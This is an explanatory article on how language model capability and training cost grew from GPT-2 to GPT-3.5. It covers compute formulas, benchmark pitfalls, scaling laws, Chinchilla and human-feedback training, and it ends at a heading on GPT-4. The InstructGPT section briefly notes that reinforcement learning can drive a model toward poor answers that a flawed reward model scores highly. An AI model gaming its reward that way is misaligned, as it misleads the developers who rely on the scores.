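# Language model capability growth from GPT-2 to o3, and the rise in training costs

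## How capability and training cost are measured

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It can write essays, answer questions or produce computer code by picking one of those words, adding it to the text and predicting again. In 2019 the American company OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote loosely coherent paragraphs. At the end of 2024 the company announced o3, which scored near or above some groups of people on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test made of visual puzzles. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the largest models has multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016.

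Results for both capability and training cost depend on how they are measured. A model can score higher than people on a test under some conditions and lower under others, and two credible estimates of the same model's training cost can differ twentyfold.

### How developers train a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

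Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in passages from a very large body of text. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little tendency to do what a user asks.

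Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers may continue training the model on selected examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

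Reasoning models such as o3 are trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This takes extra computation for every question (test-time compute), on top of the computation used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, and less from model size alone. The size of the pretraining run is therefore a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2020.

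### Loss and perplexity

The most direct way to measure a language model is to test its predictions on text that it did not see in training. For each token, the tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes −ln *p*. A confident correct prediction gives a value near zero, and a token that the model considered unlikely gives a large one. The loss is the average over all *n* tokens of the test text:

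Loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. Suppose the test text has only two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693 and 2.079. The loss is their average, 1.386, so the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

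*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of parameters lowered loss by about 5% when data and training time were not the limit. A 5% fall in loss from 3.00 to 2.85, for example, lowers perplexity from about 20 to about 17. Loss is comparable only between models that split the same test text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens mean fewer and harder predictions. It also does not show whether a model can solve an equation or repair a program.

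### Training compute

Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers). For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four.

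GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

The formula omits attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Brown and colleagues say attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. For GPT-3, a fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a share of about 1.4%.

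How parameters are counted can cause a larger discrepancy. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's team excluded the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, while a 2022 DeepMind study included them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that leaving them out causes a large, systematic error for small models. Vocabulary embeddings make up nearly a third of the parameters in the smallest version of GPT-3, which has 125 million parameters, but less than half a percent in the full version. The formula also assumes that every parameter is active for every token, which is not true of all designs.

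When a developer has not published the number of parameters or tokens, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. The European Commission accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers work out their duties under the EU's AI Act, some of which depend on training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the run achieved half of that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Much of the uncertainty comes from that assumption. At 40% instead of 50%, the estimate would be a fifth lower.

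Training compute totals also depend on which operations count as training. For the largest models, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but excludes failed experiments and the testing of finished models. Applying the 6 × parameters × tokens formula to pretraining alone therefore underestimates the total for a model with heavy post-training.

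### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, for example several thousand multiple-choice questions on law and chemistry. A score of 70% is hard to interpret by itself, so many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

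Comparisons between models and people depend on which people were tested and under what conditions. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only if the benchmark's makers explain how they measured it and whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose any differences between the human and model versions of a test.

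Practice is often looser. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. It found no human baseline in 52 of them, and a further 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. The study then tested 153 people on such questions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards answered 67% correctly, while those who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time answered 81% correctly. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than the first group and only 6 scored higher than the second. The experiment used images, and few text benchmarks restrict viewing in this way, but their time limits and instructions also vary.

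The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as badly. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try, its expected score rises to 97% when it gets ten independent tries per problem and credit for any success. Pooling several people's attempts raises human scores in the same way. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which crowd-workers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. A model scoring 80% would be well above the average worker but well below the ten workers combined.

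Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for strings of up to 13 words that also appeared in test questions, then rescored the model on the questions without a match. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 82.3% to 79.3%, and on most other tests the change was small. The score on DROP, a reading test, fell much more, from 36.5 to 29.5, but the training data contained only its reading passages, not the questions or answers. The team thought a likelier explanation was that the few unmatched questions were of a different kind. This type of search is therefore prone to false alarms, and it can miss reworded questions. A software bug had also kept the team from removing some overlaps before training. Retraining was too expensive,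 so they dropped several affected benchmarks from the paper.

Even a clean test wears out. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, small differences between them may be noise, and the test can no longer register improvement. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its results no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

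Saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index runs from 0 to 1, and the team treats 0.7 and above as high. For example, the best model might score 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best 88%. The method uses the square root of the number of questions, here 100, as the sample size to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The standard error is then 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

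By this standard, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated. The count depends heavily on the square-root adjustment. If all 10,000 questions in the example counted in full, the index would fall almost to zero. In the team's checks, most benchmarks changed category when the adjustment changed, although their ranking stayed much the same. Keeping the test questions secret did not appear to prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure.

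Benchmark saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, but it also makes progress hard to follow over several years. A test that suited GPT-2 is far too easy for o3, so long-term comparisons need scales that combine many benchmarks or rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

### Four meanings of "training cost"

Reports often give a model's training cost without specifying what the figure includes. Cottier and colleagues distinguish four quantities. Their estimates for GPT-4 are based on hardware prices and how much chip time training probably took.

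| Type of cost | What it includes | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized | The share of the hardware's value used up by the final training run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Cloud-rental | The chip time of the final run at public rental prices | No separate figure; on average about twice the amortized cost |
| Acquisition | The full purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment | $800 million |
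| Development | The final run, experiments, failed attempts and research staff | $90 million for hardware, plus staff and energy |

The acquisition cost is 20 times the amortized cost because the hardware keeps most of its value after the run and is then used for other work. A company needs the amortized cost to judge whether a model will pay for itself, while the acquisition cost shows how much capital a newcomer would have to raise. Rental prices are easy to look up, but they tend to overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or have negotiated a discount. For the four models with estimated development costs, research staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total. None of the four measures includes the cost of the data centre building or of buying training data.

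For models trained on graphics chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for amortized cost and 0.5 to 2 times for acquisition cost. For GPT-4, that means an amortized cost of $12 million to $160 million and an acquisition cost of $400 million to $1.6 billion. These ranges do not overlap, so confusing the two definitions can introduce a larger error than the uncertainty in either estimate.

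### Growth factors and doubling times

Costs and compute have grown roughly exponentially, that is, by a similar factor each year. An annual growth factor *g* converts into a doubling time as follows:

Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

At 2.4-fold annual growth, amortized cost doubles about every 9.5 months (12 × 0.693 / 0.875). The 90% range for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9, corresponds to doubling times of 12 to about 8 months.

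Small differences in the annual growth factor compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies the cost by 80, compared with 32 at 2.0 times a year and 205 at 2.9.

Two data points can also be converted to an annual rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates training compute at 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, released in late May 2020, and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Compute therefore grew about 67-fold in 2.8 years, or 4.5-fold a year. This fits the group's wider finding that the compute used to train leading models has recently grown by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. Compute has grown faster than cost, so each operation has become cheaper.

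## From GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2019 to 2020: the same design made larger

Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, OpenAI increased training compute roughly a hundredfold but barely changed the model's design. GPT-3 succeeded at many tasks that GPT-2 had failed, which was early evidence of how much language models gain from scale.

### GPT-2 and tasks without task-specific training

In 2019, developers usually built a translation or question-answering system by training a model on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested whether a model could do such tasks without this training. They reasoned that ordinary web pages already contain examples of many tasks. For instance, an article may quote a French sentence and then give the English. A model that predicts such pages well also has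 to predict the translation, so it should learn something about translating.

To collect varied and readable text, the team gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least 3 from other users. The resulting dataset, WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The team left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They trained four models on WebText, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

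GPT-2 did best on tests close to its training task. In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on this test from 99.8 to 8.6 and raised the best accuracy from 19% to 53%. Most of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Blocking very common words that rarely end a sentence raised accuracy to 63%.

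Results on other tasks were weaker:

- **Reading comprehension.** On CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but people score 89. GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.
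- **Summarization.** The team added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after news articles to prompt a summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random. It confused details such as the number of cars in a crash. Without the "TL;DR:" hint its score fell to 15.0, so a few characters of text were enough to steer the model towards a task.
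- **Translation.** From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Replacing each word using a bilingual word list worked slightly better. It scored 11.5 from French to English, although the team had filtered out foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.
- **Factual questions.** GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the Natural Questions test correctly. Systems that could look up documents managed 30% to 50%.

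Radford and colleagues called this performance far from usable. But scores mostly rose with model size, and the smallest model answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly. GPT-2's predictions on unseen text were also still improving when training stopped, so even GPT-2 had not learned all it could from its training data. Both findings suggested that a larger model would do better.

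OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because of concerns about malicious use, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released progressively larger versions during the year. The first was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review.

### The Kaplan scaling laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how quickly loss falls as models of this kind grow. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

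Loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 for parameters *N*, not counting embeddings

Loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 for training tokens *D*

Loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 for training compute *C*

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The first two laws hold only when nothing else limits the model, and the third assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens. The exponents matter more because they set the rate of improvement.

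Ten times more compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, a fall of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve as follows:

| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 8.4 |

Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer can estimate the loss of a very large training run from much smaller ones. Kaplan and colleagues warned, however, that smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

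The network's proportions mattered far less than its size. A wide model with only 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This suggested that enlarging the model was more worthwhile than redesigning it.

The team also found that as the compute budget *C* grows, the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the amount of data as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5 times larger and use only about twice as much text.

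This advice looks odd at first. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, so data would seem the better purchase. The explanation lies in another of Kaplan's formulas, for a model that has plenty of text but trains for a limited number of steps *S*:

Loss = (*N*c / *N*)^0.077 + (*S*c / *S*)^0.76

*N*c and *S*c are constants. The first term is the penalty for a small model, and the second is the penalty for short training. Training for ten times as many steps cuts the second term by 83%, while making the model ten times larger cuts the first by only 16%. As training continues, the remaining penalty soon comes mostly from the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised training very large models and stopping well before their loss levelled off.

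"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not hold indefinitely. It recommended increasing data so slowly as compute grew that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days and 10^12 parameters, with an uncertainty of about tenfold in either direction.

### What changed in GPT-3

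Training compute rose from tens of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2 to 3,640 for GPT-3, about a third of the amount at which Kaplan's team expected their scaling laws to fail. Brown and colleagues found that loss still departed at most slightly from the predicted trend.

GPT-3 used GPT-2's architecture and its way of splitting text into tokens. The one design change was that some layers related each token only to part of the preceding text, which saves computation. The number of layers doubled to 96, and the model could take in 2,048 tokens at once instead of 1,024. Most of the growth to 175 billion parameters came from wider layers.

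The training data grew too. The team started from 45 terabytes of compressed web text from Common Crawl, a public archive, and filtered it to 570 gigabytes by favouring pages that resembled known high-quality sources. They added books, English Wikipedia and a larger version of WebText, and sampled the better sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

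The team also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between the eight models come from size and the compute that goes with it, not from the data. Comparisons between GPT-2 and GPT-3 combine the effects of size, compute and data.

### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting several solved examples of a task into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one. A prompt for translation might read:

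```
cheese = fromage
bread = pain
apple =
```

The most likely continuation is "pomme", so a model that predicts the text well also completes the task. Its parameters do not change, and a different prompt can set a different task immediately. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters and typically needs thousands of examples or more.

Radford and colleagues had already given GPT-2 examples in this way for translation and factual questions. Brown's team compared three conditions systematically: an instruction without examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as fitted into the input, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On tests that GPT-2 had also taken, GPT-3 scored much higher:

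| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| CoQA, word overlap | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 |

Size explains only part of these gains. About 7% of the words in GPT-3's training data were in languages other than English, while GPT-2's team had tried to remove such text. The translation scores therefore also reflect different data. GPT-2's LAMBADA score includes the filter for common words, and its Natural Questions and translation scores come from prompts with examples.

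Brown and colleagues rewrote the LAMBADA test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved examples in the prompt, which made clear that the answer was a single final word. The GPT-2 team had worked around the lack of such a cue with a filter. The new format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none.

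On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 71.2% when given examples in its prompt. It answered from its parameters alone, while the best fine-tuned system, which scored 68.0%, could search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, which tests more detailed knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while the best fine-tuned model without document search scored 36.6%.

### Which abilities grew with size

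The scores of the smaller models show how uneven the gains were. All the figures below are few-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Task | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 37.0 | 50.6 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
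| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Judging whether one text implies another (ANLI, round 1) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Accuracy on science questions rose steadily, while accuracy on addition rose from almost zero to 100% over the two largest steps. Some of that sudden rise may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct number. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on whole three-digit answers rises from about 13% to 73%.

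GPT-3's addition became less accurate as the numbers got longer. It added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but four-digit numbers only about 25% of the time and five-digit numbers less than 10%. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

On some tasks GPT-3 did little or no better than guessing. It scored 49.4% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and where guessing gives 50%. It scored between 34% and 40% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the tasks it did poorly on involved comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that reading only from left to right might be a handicap, because such tasks can require going back over a passage. Reversing a word is also hard, because the model processes tokens and not individual letters.

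Generated prose had improved more clearly. In one experiment, about 80 people per model tried to tell model-written news articles of around 200 words from human-written ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Longer texts still contained repetitions and contradictions.

Before GPT-3, some researchers had argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward, because doubling model size had recently gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. GPT-3's 18-point gain over the previous best counted against this argument, although part of the gain came from the new prompt format. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities emerged merely from scale. Several expected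 the trend to continue.

### Reasoning or recall

Few-shot scores alone cannot show how GPT-3 reached its answers. It might have learned a new task from the examples in the prompt, or the examples might have helped it identify a task it had already learned in training. In some cases it might have memorised the answer from its training data.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized its arithmetic answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made errors such as failing to carry a 1, which suggested that it was computing answers rather than recalling them. However, the search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it would have missed problems in tables or other formats.

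GPT-3's lower accuracy on longer numbers is a reason to doubt that it learned a general procedure for addition. If errors are independent, 80% accuracy on three-digit addition corresponds to about 93% per digit. A general procedure with that error rate would get roughly 69% of five-digit sums right, but GPT-3 got under 10%. It seems to have learned something that worked best on short numbers, though irregular splitting of long numbers into tokens could also have hurt its accuracy.

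The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. GPT-3 removed stray symbols correctly in 8% of cases without examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are probably rare in web text, although the team could not rule out that some were there. Translation is the weakest evidence, because a prompt of a few dozen sentences could not teach a language.

The model could also have recalled answers directly on some tests. Its training data contained 132 of the 273 problems in the Winograd test, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Excluding the problems that the search flagged lowered the score by only 2.6%, so memorized answers were probably not the main reason for the score.

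Brown and colleagues thought the balance between learning and recognition probably varied by task, but they left the question open. The evidence supports limited adaptation to new patterns, but not a general ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. GPT-3 later scored 0% on ARC-AGI, whose puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar.

### What people thought GPT-3 cost

Training costs were already a concern before GPT-3 appeared. *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, published in April 2020, put the cost of a model with 1.5 billion parameters at $80,000 to $1.6 million. The low figure covers one training run, and the high one adds repeated runs and the search for good settings. The paper also estimated that a single run of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, cost more than $1.3 million at list prices.

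Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's training compute but no price. The figure of $4.6 million came from Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an analysis for Lambda, a company that rents out chips. Li calculated that the run would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100, the type of chip OpenAI had used, at the lowest cloud price then available. The result implies a speed of about 28 trillion operations a second and a price of about $1.50 an hour:

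3.14 × 10^23 FLOP / (2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or 3.1 million hours

3.1 million hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

The small difference from $4.6 million comes from rounding. The figure is based on cloud rental prices, so it estimates what an outsider would have paid for the final run, not what OpenAI spent. If the chips ran at half the assumed speed, the cost would double. Later estimates differ mainly because they use different speeds and prices.

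### How researchers revised the scaling laws

GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, in line with Kaplan's advice. In 2022 DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, with exponents of roughly 0.5 each instead of 0.73 and 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore increase both about 3.2-fold, rather than make the model 5 times larger and double the data. By that standard GPT-3 was too large for its amount of training text.

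The formula for loss changed as well. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* describes the newer form, which adds a constant *E* for the uncertainty in language that no model can remove:

Loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*A*, *B*, α and β are also fitted to experiments. Adding parameters or data reduces only the part of the loss above *E*, so α and β are not directly comparable with Kaplan's exponents. The rule that ten times more compute cuts total loss by 11% therefore describes the range his team measured, and it cannot hold as loss approaches *E*.

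*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute a developer saves by switching from Kaplan's split to the newer one. Above about 10^23 FLOP, close to the size of GPT-3's training run, the saving approximately follows a power law in compute, so Kaplan's advice became more wasteful as training runs grew.

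## From GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2021 to 2023: more data, human feedback and more compute

GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, but OpenAI had trained it on little text for its size, and it often failed to do what a user asked. In 2022 DeepMind found that a smaller model trained on more text could outperform a larger one trained with the same compute, and OpenAI used human ratings to train models to follow instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, also used far more training compute than GPT-3.

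### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more text

In early 2022 most of the largest language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which revised Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens, drew on more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The DeepMind team estimated the best split of a compute budget *C* in three ways:

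- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and found which size reached the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as *C*^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too little text before the budget ran out, so the lowest loss lay in between. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.
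- They fitted a formula for loss, with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*, to the results of all the runs and calculated the best split from it. The exponents were 0.46 and 0.54.

In all three estimates, parameters and training tokens grow at close to the same rate, and the team settled on about 20 tokens per parameter. They projected that a model of GPT-3's size needs around 4 trillion tokens.

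Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and the small adjustments at the end improve a model noticeably. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all runs and measured some losses partway through, so it overestimated the loss that shorter training would reach. DeepMind's team matched the schedule to the length of each run.

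The formula fit itself contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula supports a ratio of about 20:

Loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / *D*^0.3658

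DeepMind tested its advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The corrected formula shows why this should help:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
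| Loss due to limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The predicted loss falls by little more than 1%, but test scores rose much more. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied language problems, the average rose from 54.4% for Gopher to 65.1% for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm and split text into tokens slightly differently, which may explain some of the gain. DeepMind had only these two models to compare at this scale.

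Chinchilla's smaller size also cut the computation needed to generate each token to about a quarter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for lowering training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a still smaller model on far more text, because the savings on every answer can outweigh the extra training.

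### Instruction tuning and human feedback

A model trained only to continue text may treat a question as the start of a document. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer such requests, with the help of about 40 contractors. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. The training had three steps:

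1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers. This kind of fine-tuning on instructions and good responses is instruction tuning.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several model answers, usually between four and nine, from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters that gives each answer a score.
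3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, so nobody had to rate them during this step.

The reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a contractor prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices the contractors made. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

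The reward model is only a rough guide to what people want. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the language model to give bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model's token probabilities moved away from those it had after the demonstration step.

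OpenAI named the finished models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

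The raters judged how well each model handled customers' requests, more than half of which were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so their preference does not mean that the small model knew more than GPT-3. Human-feedback training lowered scores on some standard tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the losses, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some reading-comprehension tests.

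The choice of training examples also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. The team thought this was because public collections contain mostly tasks that software can score easily, such as classification and question answering, and these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

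On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure excludes the contractors' pay, but for these customers human feedback was a cheaper way to improve the model than making it larger.

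### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

OpenAI next applied this kind of training to newer base models. According to the online explainer *GPT is something really wide*, OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 models on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, while the data for earlier models stopped in October 2019. The series included a base model for completing code and several versions tuned to follow instructions.

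OpenAI released ChatGPT, a sibling model to InstructGPT built on GPT-3.5 and adapted for conversation, in November 2022. In March 2023 it began selling developers access to ChatGPT's model. Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that the model cost a tenth as much to use as text-davinci-003, until then the company's most powerful GPT-3 model.

GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3.5's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of newer data, code, tuning and scale.

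### GPT-4's results and what OpenAI withheld

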